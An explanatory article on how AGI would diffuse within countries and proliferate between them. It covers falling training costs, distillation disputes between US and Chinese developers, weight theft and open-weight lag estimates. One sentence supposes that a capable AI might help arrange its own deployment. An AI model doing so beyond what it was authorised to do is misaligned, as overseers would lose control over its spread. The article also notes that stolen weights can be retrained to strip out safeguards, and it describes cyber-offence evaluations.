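# How AGI would spread within and between countries after its first developers build it

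## What it means for AGI to spread

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all economically valuable cognitive work at least as well as people can. Nobody has built it yet. If one or a few companies build it, other firms will try to buy or copy it, and government agencies and other countries will want it too. Spread among actors within one country is usually called diffusion. Spread to other states, or to groups that no state controls, is called proliferation, a term from nuclear policy. How fast each happens, and who can speed it up or slow it down, are largely separate questions from who builds AGI first.

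People have disagreed about the definition of AGI for about as long as the term has existed. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Mark Gubrud first used it in a 1997 paper, for systems that rival the human brain and can be used wherever an operation would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, independently coined the term in 2001. The companies now trying to build AGI also define it differently. According to *Pathways to AGI* (2026), OpenAI defines it as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, while Google defines it as AI that at least matches humans at most cognitive tasks.

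For studying how AGI spreads, whether a definition tests cognitive ability or economic work matters more than whether it requires AI to match people or to surpass them. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) measure AI against the cognitive abilities of a well-educated adult, but they warn that the result does not directly predict automation or economic diffusion. A definition based on the work AI can do is closer to what everyone who gets AGI after the first developer would want from it. But it is vague, because someone has to decide which tasks count and how many are "most", as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a survey for the research organisation RAND.

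Takeoff is the period in which AI capability and its effects grow much faster than before, partly because AI speeds up AI research. (Some forecasters use the word more narrowly, for the period between human-level AI and AI far beyond it.) Delays in getting AI matter more during a takeoff. When models improve slowly, a country that gets them late has a somewhat worse product for a while, but during a takeoff the same delay could leave it several generations of models behind.

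A modern AI model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights. Developers set the weights through training, which means repeatedly adjusting them against examples, using huge quantities of specialised chips. Running the finished model also takes chips each time someone uses it. The chips and computing time needed for training and running models are called compute. Anyone who has the file and enough compute can run the model without anyone else's permission.

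Most users have only hosted access. They send requests to computers operated by the developer or a cloud company and receive answers, while the weights stay on those computers. The provider can record a request, charge for it or refuse it. Some developers let anyone download the weights, and a model released this way is called an open-weight model. But Solaiman (2023) notes in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* that ordinary consumer hardware is unlikely to be able to run a large model. A free download is therefore of limited use to someone without a data centre.

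### Building it, running it, putting it to work

A country could "have" AGI in three senses. Somebody there may be able to build it, that is, to train a model at that level and then presumably the next one. People there may only be able to run or use it, either from weights on local machines or through hosted access. Or firms and agencies there may have put it to work, changing who does what in ways that show up in their output. This third sense is called adoption, and most of the economic gain would come from it.

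Sarma and colleagues make a similar distinction between stages in time. A capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it. Later it goes into products that many people use, and later still it begins to affect productivity, jobs or the balance between states. They stress that the first stage may come well before the second, because law, regulation or strategy can delay the release of a finished system. They offer two historical comparisons for the gap between use and effect. American manufacturing took two to four decades to get sectorwide productivity gains from electrification, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. The electrification figure is about adoption and the ChatGPT figure is about access and light use, so both could hold for AGI at once.

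Suppose any firm in a middle-sized country can subscribe to an American company's AGI, but no local organisation has the weights, no local data centre could run them, and only a couple of banks and a software company have rebuilt their work around the service. The country would have AGI in the sense that its firms could use it. But it couldn't build one, its productivity statistics would hardly change, and it would lose the service if the provider or the provider's government cut off access.

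Users have already lost hosted access to AI models. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) recounts that in June 2026 a US export-control directive required Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to bar foreign nationals from two models called Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users, including Americans, until the government lifted the controls.

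A country can also lead in building AI and lag in using it. The United States leads the world in AI innovation but ranks only 21st in use, according to Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven*. The newest figures in that series, for the second quarter of 2026, put use at 33.0% of working-age people in the United States, 64.3% in Singapore and 18.8% worldwide, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *微软报告* (2026). Singapore has no frontier developer (a company or state project working at or near the highest capability yet reached). The series counts everyone aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in the period. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) bases this estimate on the company's own usage data, corrected for factors such as device share and internet access. Somebody who asked a chatbot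 for a recipe counts the same as somebody who used it for half their work. So the ranking is decent evidence that the countries that lead in building AI are not always the ones that use it most, but weak evidence about how much AI has changed work.

This evidence is also about a forerunner of AGI. As of December 2026, the strongest models can work as agents and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, but no public model does nearly all cognitive work. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls their abilities "jagged" because they excel at some hard tasks and fail at easier ones.

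Today's models are therefore an imperfect guide, and AGI could spread faster or more slowly than they have. A firm that adopts a jagged model has to keep people to catch its mistakes, so firms may adopt AGI faster than they adopt current models. A capable enough system might also help arrange its own deployment, as Sarma and colleagues suggest. But governments and developers have let most models spread fairly freely so far, perhaps because the models were not yet very valuable as a workforce or a weapon, and they may be less willing to do the same with AGI.

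### Leicht's three stages

*The AI Takeoff Political Economy*, a January 2025 essay by Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, divides the politics of AGI into three stages: its development, its diffusion within a country and its proliferation between countries. The essay's central claim is that politics may decide the outcome at each stage, even if the engineering goes well.

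At the building stage, developers depend on governments for things like permits and electricity for data centres, and Leicht thinks they are too confident that the support will last. American technology leaders had publicly allied themselves with one party, so the other party could retaliate with strict regulation if it won a majority. An accident could also end the support, just as growth in American nuclear power stalled after the accident at Three Mile Island. A war could end it too, if a government suddenly needed the money and energy for something more urgent.

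Leicht's best example of the diffusion stage is American ports, which for about two months in 2024 looked as though they might automate. The longshoremen's union stopped automation, even though the gains were large and rival countries already had automated ports. Leicht expects AGI to create many more groups like the longshoremen, and more powerful ones, because white-collar workers are richer, more numerous and less concentrated in a few places. Many other people would resist out of fear, whether or not their own jobs were at stake.

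Leicht sees no plan for proliferation. Governments may forbid the export of weights. Existing limits on chip sales would restrict countries more as running the models takes more compute. Armed forces would keep their best systems to themselves. Countries shut out by these barriers might conclude that they are on "death ground", an old military phrase for a position where one must fight or die. Some might submit to an AI power in return for access, and some might strike first, as Germany did in 1914 out of fear of Russia's growing strength. Citizens who gave up on their governments could turn to erratic political movements or leave for countries that have AGI.

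Leicht allows one exception. Simply having built a system might solve these problems if it were powerful enough, but that would require AI capabilities of a quite specific and extreme kind.

The essay relies on analogy and includes no measurements, so it probably establishes less than its confident tone suggests. The port case shows that a well-organised group can block a technology in an industry where it controls access. In plenty of office work nobody has that control, and an employee can open a chatbot without a union's consent. Electrification also fits the thesis poorly. Economists usually attribute its long delay to the time it took to redesign factories, so a technology can spread slowly with hardly any political conflict. Politics has not stopped much AI construction so far either. Brookings expects five American companies to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026,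 much of it on AI infrastructure.

The worry about proliferation has held up better. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual skill at finding security flaws in software, and offered it only to a short list of partners, all of them American corporations by Leicht's account. OpenAI then limited a similar model of its own. Leicht's *Cut Off*, published the following month, treats this as the start of a trend. It changes the earlier picture because governments are only one source of restrictions. Developers imposed the first ones, and a shortage of chips also limits access. The restrictions affected American start-ups as well as foreign ministries. The three stages were never likely to arrive in order, and this evidence suggests that the struggle over access, at home and abroad, has started before anyone has AGI.

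### Who wants faster spread, and who wants slower

Developers have reasons both to spread access to their models and to limit it. They need a great many paying customers to recover the cost of training. But every answer they sell uses scarce compute, and competitors can train cheaper models on those answers, a practice known as distillation. So the typical frontier developer wants to host its models for many users on its own terms while keeping tight control of the weights. It may also want some of its data centres abroad. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, Leicht suggested that developers would like to depend less on one country's politics and on local tolerance for data centres.

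Chip makers and cloud companies earn money wherever somebody installs or rents a chip, so export controls reduce their sales. Leicht expects cloud companies that have invested in foreign data centres to lobby Washington hard against any order to cut those countries off.

Firms that would adopt AGI mostly want the best model no later than their competitors get it, and don't necessarily want everyone to have it. Companies without early access have good reason to complain about restrictions, while those with early access have a head start to protect and may be more easily persuaded by security arguments for restricting others.

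Workers' interests also differ. Those whose tasks AGI would take over have reason to want slower adoption or compensation, while those who could earn more with it may want it sooner. The losers could matter politically well before there are many of them. One theme of ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, a conversation with Leicht, is that even a little AI-driven unemployment could upend national politics, especially if agents replace junior office staff and eliminate the jobs where careers begin.

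Security agencies would like to see a new model first and to limit who else has access. Leicht gives the example of the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service. If it holds a stock of secret software flaws, it has an obvious motive to learn which of them a new model can find, and to use those before everybody else installs a fix. Leicht is guessing at the agency's incentives, not reporting what it has done. If the guess is right, the agency's interest conflicts directly with that of the companies waiting to repair their systems.

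A rival state wants AGI for itself and, failing that, wants the leading state to slow down. How far the rival would go may depend less on what AGI can do than on what its government believes AGI can do. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers, James Fearon doubts that AGI would let one nuclear power safely disarm another. Karl Mueller replies, in effect, that this may not help much if a frightened government expects to be disarmed and attacks to prevent it.

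Middle powers are states with real economic or diplomatic weight but no frontier developer of their own. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) advises them to compete at adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies, where they could even lead. The Brookings analysis instead emphasizes keeping enough capacity, choice and bargaining power that dependence does not turn into subordination. Most of these countries presumably want both, but the two can conflict. The quickest way to get AGI into a country's hospitals and tax offices is to buy hosted access from an American company, but the more the country relies on that access, the more it stands to lose if the US government decides to restrict it.

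## How a capability leaves its first developer

A competitor that wants to match a frontier developer's model can train its own from scratch, learn the methods from papers or former employees, train on the model's answers, or steal the weights. Developers also sometimes choose to release the weights, which makes these steps unnecessary. A company that has reproduced a model can probably build the next one too, but a company that stole the weights may not know much about how to improve the model.

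### Reproduction at falling cost

A follower can wait, because training a model to a given standard gets cheaper every year. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the example of a program that classifies images with 93% accuracy on a standard test, which cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic reported the same performance for a tenth of the price.

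Their model of this process has two steps. Money buys computing operations, at a rate that depends on chips, and operations buy performance, at a rate that depends on training methods. If *i* is the sum invested, *f_h* the conversion of dollars into operations and *f_a* the conversion of operations into performance, then performance *p* is

*p = f_a(f_h(i))*

Over time, a dollar buys more compute, and a given amount of compute produces better performance. The number of operations AI chips provide per dollar has roughly doubled every two years, and between 2012 and 2022 better algorithms halved the compute needed for image recognition about every nine months. "Performance" here means something directly measurable, such as how often a model predicts the next word correctly. Capabilities, meaning the real problems a model can solve, may appear quite suddenly while performance rises smoothly.

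An improvement in either conversion has two effects. A given level of performance costs less, so more actors can reach it (the access effect), and a given budget buys more performance, so the largest investors reach new levels first (the performance effect). Cheaper training therefore doesn't by itself let anyone catch up, because it also helps whoever is ahead.

Suppose, for illustration, that training a model to a certain level of capability costs $100 million today and that training costs fall threefold a year. Three organisations have fixed budgets of $1 million, $10 million and $1 billion. The last three columns of the table show how much training each budget buys, measured at today's costs.

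| Years from now | Cost of the level | $1 million budget | $10 million budget | $1 billion budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $1 million | $10 million | $1 billion |
| 1 | $33 million | $3 million | $30 million | $3 billion |
| 2 | $11 million | $9 million | $90 million | $9 billion |
| 3 | $3.7 million | $27 million | $270 million | $27 billion |
| 4 | $1.2 million | $81 million | $810 million | $81 billion |
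| 5 | $0.4 million | $243 million | $2.4 billion | $243 billion |

The billion-dollar developer can afford the level immediately. The $10 million company can afford it after about 2.1 years and the $1 million group after 4.2, by which time the leader can afford a training run that would cost about $100 billion today. The delay between any two of them is the logarithm of the ratio of their budgets divided by the logarithm of the factor by which the cost falls each year. With these numbers, the $10 million company would stay 4.2 years behind the leader indefinitely.

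The threefold annual fall in the example is invented, but it is close to published estimates. *AI* (2026), a research brief from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, uses an estimate that effective compute doubles about every eight months, or grows 2.8-fold a year. That estimate seems to cover only better algorithms. If so, adding better chips brings the total to about fourfold a year, and the two waits in the example shrink to 1.7 and 3.3 years.

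Pilz and colleagues point out that the simple version of the model makes three false assumptions: that budgets stay constant, that everyone gets each improvement at once, and that nobody can use a model they did not train. The largest investors have raised their spending fastest. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023, about twenty times as much as GPT-3. These investors also keep some methods to themselves, and a few design their own chips, all of which lengthens their lead. Hosted access and released weights shorten it, because they let people use a model they could not have afforded to train.

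### Do cheap models converge on the best ones?

In their working paper *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, summarised in a brief from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson of MIT expect the leader's advantage to shrink even if the leader keeps outspending everyone. They compare two developers who start with $1,000. One multiplies its training budget by 3.6 every year, and the other never spends more than $1,000. The gap between their models widens at first, then narrows.

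This happens because of diminishing returns. In simplified form, a language model's prediction error is

*error = E + k / C^a*

where *C* is effective compute, *E* is error that no amount of compute can remove, and *k* and *a* are positive constants. The second term is the avoidable error. The leader can never be ahead by more than the cheap model's own avoidable error, and that shrinks every year as chips and algorithms improve.

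Suppose, hypothetically, that each tenfold increase in effective compute removes 30% of the remaining avoidable error, and that the leader has a hundred times as much compute as the follower. If the follower's avoidable error is 100 units, the leader's is 49. Once progress has given both a hundred times more effective compute, the follower's is 49 and the leader's is 24. The leader still has a hundred times as much compute, but its advantage has fallen from 51 units to 25.

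Pilz and colleagues would not dispute the arithmetic, since they say themselves that a ceiling on useful performance, or returns that diminish quickly enough, would let smaller actors catch up. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a better one is hardly worth paying for. The disagreement is over whether further reductions in error keep producing abilities that matter. Pilz and colleagues assume that for most purposes they do, while Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson treat a small difference in error as a small difference in what the models can be used for.

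For AGI, the first assumption looks safer, at least for a while. A slight difference in average error might separate a system that can finish a month-long research project from one that loses track of the task in the second week. The MIT researchers also find convergence on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, but some convergence there is inevitable because scores can't exceed 100%. They are unsure whether their result holds for models that go beyond imitating people, such as by learning from synthetic data, and they accept that small advantages can matter a lot in contests between adversaries. Those exceptions cover much of what governments worry about. The argument is more persuasive for work with a natural limit on quality, such as processing invoices, where a cheap model could soon be as good as anyone needs.

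Either way, the first level of AGI would eventually become affordable to many organisations. Neither paper settles how much better the leader's systems would be by then.

### Ideas, and the people who carry them

Later developers don't have to rediscover everything the first one did. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), which analyzes whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute can compete, gives the example of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came fairly close to reproducing it within seven months, knowing only the broad outline of its design. On one accuracy measure, their version scored 80.3%, against 90.2% for the original. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem before answering), several other developers had their own within months, sometimes using several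 times less training compute.

They learned from o1, among other things, that the approach worked. Much of the cost of research goes on ideas that fail, so other developers can use a competitor's success to decide where to spend their money. But they still have to work out the details and train a model, which might take another three months while the leader moves on. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs. They presumably would not do that if they could copy a complete recipe.

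Developers used to publish more about how they built their models. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but disclosed almost nothing of the kind about GPT-4 in 2023. By then, Pilz and colleagues thought, improvements in efficiency were spreading mainly through employees who changed companies. A new employee can explain which approaches succeeded and which failed, while even very open papers tend to leave out the failures. The employee can't bring the compute, and usually can't bring the data or code.

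Hiring researchers costs much less than a training run, but it often favours the leading developer. Junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at the Chinese developer DeepSeek by Epoch AI's estimate. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Some researchers leave OpenAI for smaller companies such as Mistral AI in France, but others move from universities and small companies to the richest developers.

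Ideas also flow from followers to leaders. Chinese companies still publish a lot, so American researchers can read about DeepSeek's methods. According to industry accounts in *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the "Months Behind" Myth in LLM Labs*, other Chinese developers build on the base models that DeepSeek releases, which may save them more work than any paper would. Epoch AI doubts that borrowed ideas can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute.

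How far departing employees would spread AGI depends on what the last step in building it turns out to be. A single researcher could take one simple insight with them. But if AGI requires an enormous training run and hundreds of small engineering tricks spread across several teams, a departing employee would take only part of what is needed.

### Distillation

Distillation is quicker and needs no contact with the leading company's staff. A developer assembles questions or tasks, sends them to a stronger model (the teacher) and saves the answers. The developer then discards the bad answers and trains its own model (the student) to imitate the rest. The student picks up some of the teacher's behaviour, even though its developer has never seen the teacher's weights.

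The amounts of data can be small. In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and made 10,750 training examples in two languages for a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes this and several later projects. The method appeals to developers because they can pay for an expensive answer once and then reuse it.

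Distillation used to mean only training a student model on the teacher's probabilities for every possible output, which give much more information than the answer alone. Hosted services don't reveal those probabilities in the necessary form, so Nathan Lambert, in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, prefers to call the current practice training on synthetic data.

Distillation works best for narrow skills, especially ones for which the follower has not yet built its own training. It works less well for broad knowledge, and for almost everything when the student model is much smaller. DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1 into models of several sizes. In Epoch AI's comparison, R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a test based on a mathematics competition. A student with 32 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights) scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored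 28.9%. Distilled models may also do better on popular tests than in ordinary use.

Reinforcement learning also limits how much a developer can gain from distillation. Developers now get much of a model's reasoning skill by having it attempt tasks that a program can check, then strengthening whatever led to success. Another model's answers are a poor substitute for these attempts. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, therefore describes distilled data as mainly a "cold start". A model that never succeeds at a task has nothing to strengthen, and a few good examples get it past that point. The examples aren't essential, since DeepSeek trained one version of R1 without them, though less efficiently.

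Epoch AI guesses that distillation could cut the compute a follower needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

### The dispute between Washington and Beijing

In February 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said that others had distilled their models without permission. Lawfare cites one case of 100,000 queries to Google's Gemini. Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to obtain more than 16 million exchanges with Claude: over 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and 150,000 by DeepSeek. It later attributed another 28.8 million to operators affiliated with Alibaba, the American think tank SCSP reports in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. The Claude figures are Anthropic's own counts.

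In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, took up the complaint in a memo to agencies about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", mostly by actors based in China. Axios covered the memo in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Executives of OpenAI and Anthropic told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that their companies had detected such campaigns, according to the security association ASIS.

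The most detailed accusation came on 8 September, in a joint advisory from the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (another name for Zhipu AI), and called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy, as quoted in CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*. They also objected to the famous figure of $5.6 million for training a DeepSeek model, saying it leaves out the cost of distilled data. They were more careful about Beijing's role, writing only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", as quoted in The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

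China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless the next day. Its spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. The spokesperson also accused the United States of a double standard and promised countermeasures if it acted against Chinese companies. Chen and Li (2026) report the statement in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, published in the state-run Global Times.

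The ministry has a point about distillation. The three American agencies accept that it has legitimate uses, and *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese open-weight models. But people who build on an open-weight model have its developer's permission. Anthropic's complaint is about fake accounts and broken terms of service, which the ministry's reply does not really address. The law is less clear than either government makes it sound. Distillation as such is not illegal, though American officials warned their Chinese counterparts in July that some of the activity could be intellectual property theft.

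The American government also has a security concern. Reuters found that Chinese military researchers were training defence systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026). A ban on selling to the Chinese military does little if the military can get the same outputs through someone else's account.

### How much of the catching-up does distillation explain?

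Estimates of how much distillation has helped Chinese developers differ widely. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' operations disagreed, and also credited advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The Zyphra researcher thinks people have oversold the effect, partly because Chinese companies could pay experts at home to write training examples, as American developers already do. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) find it plausible that distillation has had a significant influence, and think it deserves attention because it may be easier to fix than other kinds of borrowing.

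Lambert examined Anthropic's numbers for each firm and judged DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges too few to matter much. Moonshot and MiniMax may have collected a combined 150 to 400 billion tokens (pieces of words), which could noticeably improve the later stages of training. The equivalent dataset for Olmo 3, an American open model that Lambert worked on, had about 20 billion tokens. Even so, Lambert would not call distillation crucial to what the Chinese developers can do.

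Past gaps don't settle the matter. SCSP estimates from one index combining many benchmarks that the American lead fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then widened to about 9 by November 2025. The American agencies date the campaigns from late 2024, so the gap grew during much of the period when they were supposedly under way. It might have grown more without them, and SCSP cautions that convergence alone doesn't show what caused it.

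A crackdown on distillation should give better evidence, because it shows what happens when developers lose access to another model's answers. In October 2026, Anthropic introduced safeguards that make it harder to extract Claude's reasoning, as Zhou (2026) describes in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but did not. A person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on increasingly effective safeguards, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

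This suggests that distillation matters to at least one company, but the evidence comes from a single anonymous source, and the length of the delay is unknown. New American limits on access to chips in overseas data centres took effect the same month, so from now on it will be hard to tell the two causes apart. Z.AI also continued its work, releasing a different model, GLM-5.4, that November.

It is also unclear how far a crackdown on distillation can go. Developers can block suspicious accounts, but they have much less control over conversations that followers buy from third parties. Martindale (2026) raises this problem in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*. The American agencies suggested that providers quietly give suspected distillers altered answers, but The Next Web points out that a customer suspected by mistake would get worse answers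 and have no way of knowing.

The surest defence against distillation is to withhold the best model from the public, because nobody can distil a system without its answers. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos was a step in that direction, whatever its motive. A developer that used AGI only internally would prevent distillation, but it would also give up the revenue that pays for the compute.

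### Theft of weights

Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the entire cost of training and gets every ability the model has, including the ones that distillation transfers badly. The original developer has no control over how the stolen copy is used, and the thief can retrain it to remove any safeguards.

The thief still needs enough compute to run the model, and using AGI to replace a large workforce could take a great deal. A country with few chips would get less from the theft than one with plenty. The thief would also lack the training data, code and experience to make the next version. During a takeoff, a stolen model might be out of date within months, unless it was good enough to help its new owner develop a better one. A stolen model is already built, whereas Soviet atomic spies mostly brought home designs, and the Soviet Union still had to build its own bomb.

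Pilz and colleagues list competitors, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves. The best-known study of how to stop them is RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues. They identified 38 ways of attacking a developer, sorted attackers into five classes, from amateurs through professional criminals to the most capable states on a top-priority operation, and proposed a level of security to match each class. Developers could reach the lower levels with known methods and enough effort. The highest level was not achievable at the time, and Nevo and colleagues expected it to take years of work and help from national security agencies. So a determined major power could probably have stolen the weights of almost any model.

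An AI model like Mythos can now help an attacker break in through a software flaw or help a defender repair the flaw first. The leading developer should have some advantage as long as it has the best model and uses it on its own systems. That advantage is weaker against an employee with legitimate access or an attacker who needs only one flaw that the defender missed.

The American accusations of 2026 are mostly not about stolen weights, although they are often worded as if they were. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) describes actors "cracking into" American networks to extract models, but the memo it reports on concerns distillation. Kratsios wrote that the resulting copies do not match the full capabilities of the originals, as stolen weights would. A successful theft might stay secret, though, since neither the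 thief nor the victim would have much reason to announce it. Stealing weights may also become more tempting as rivals lose other channels, such as learning from a model's answers.

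## How far behind the followers are, and what the delay is worth

A follower's lag is the time between the first model to reach some level of capability and the follower's own model that matches it. If *T_L(c)* is the date when the leader first reached capability *c*, and *T_F(c)* is the date when the follower did, then

*lag(c) = T_F(c) − T_L(c)*

The measured delay depends on which tests stand in for *c*, how close a score counts as a match, and whether a model counts from the day its developer finishes it, sells access to it or publishes the weights. Most published estimates compare the best open-weight models with the best closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. This comparison is a fair guide to how soon a capability can no longer be controlled, because nobody can recall a file that people have already downloaded. It is a rougher guide to how far China is behind the United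 States, because Chinese companies also keep some of their models closed.

The measured lag also depends on the date of the comparison. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The strongest open-weight model in early December was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Its weights came out on 4 November, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, though neither model had changed. The first figure is the time it took to catch up, while the second is the age of the best capability that anyone could download, which increases until somebody releases a better open-weight model. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

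Both ways of counting measure past lags. On 3 December the best public model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. Nobody can know the lag for a score of 368 until an open-weight model reaches it. If followers began to fall further behind tomorrow, the published lags would take months to show it clearly.

### Why the estimates differ

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by an average of 3.5 months from January 2023 to October 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months (the headline rounds the average down to three). It tracked both groups on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and averaged how much later the open-weight models reached the same score. The lag varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best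 closed model for a while in 2024.

For each day from January to May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the last date when the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. Under this rule, a follower has caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of recalculations from randomly resampled test results, so it can count as a match while probably still being slightly worse. If the follower's score has to be strictly higher, the average lag is six months. That two-month difference is larger than the apparent increase in the lag since 2025, and the two studies also average in different ways, so together they are weak evidence that followers are losing ground.

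The choice of tests makes an even bigger difference. A 2026 comparison across 17 benchmarks set thresholds on each, usually five percentage points apart, and measured how long open-weight models took to pass each threshold after the first closed model did. Open-weight models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers are not supposed to have seen. This is probably because their developers train more heavily towards the public tests, deliberately or not. The private figure may overstate the lag, since testers often run Chinese models through third-party hosts to keep the questions secret, and a badly configured host can make a model look worse than it is. Still, the longer lag is probably the better guide to how followers' models would handle unfamiliar work, which is most of what an AGI would be used for.

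Estimates of the lag are closer together for cyber capability, meaning skill at finding and exploiting flaws in software. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. In AISI's simulated company networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack on its own, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI therefore estimated the lag at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

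Epoch AI's own cyber index gives a slightly longer lag of 6-7 months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that figure in October 2026 for GLM-5.3, the next model in the series.

| Estimate | Tests | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Broad index | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months |
| Epoch AI | Broad index | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
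| Comparison of 17 benchmarks | Public tests | 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| Comparison of 17 benchmarks | Private tests | 2026 | 8 to 10 months |
| AISI | Cyber tasks and simulated attacks | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Cyber index | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Broad index | December 2026 | 3 months, or 2 at release |

The estimates also disagree on the trend. In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. But AISI found that the gap on cyber tasks narrowed. Both could be right, because a follower can focus on catching up in particular areas. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Chinese developers have been training their open-weight models specifically to improve at cyber tasks.

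### What a lag in months leaves out

All these estimates measure the lag from when the public, or at least an outside tester, first sees the leading model. If a developer uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and an open-weight model matches it three months after the release, the true lag is six months. The follower may also have held its own model back, which would shorten the true lag. Outsiders can't observe either period. For AGI, the leader's period of internal use could be the largest source of error, since a developer whose system speeds up the developer's research has an obvious reason to use it before selling it.

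Average scores also don't show how reliable a model is over a long task. One of AISI's simulated attacks has 32 steps. If a model couldn't recover from mistakes, it would complete all 32 in 19% of attempts with a 95% success rate per step, and in 72% with a 99% rate. So two models that look nearly equal on short tasks can differ greatly in how much work people can hand over to them. Epoch AI found something similar when it gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work. Closed models did best on well-defined jobs such as coding, while open-weight models struggled even with those (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

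A follower can match the leader's model without having enough compute to run it as widely. A single run of a long AISI test cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so a shortage of chips doesn't much hold back a criminal who needs only a few good runs. But a country that wants AGI to do the work of ten million people needs enough compute to produce all that output. If it matches the leader's model after four months but has a tenth of the leader's compute, it gets roughly a tenth of the labour, and the four-month lag doesn't show when it will get the rest.

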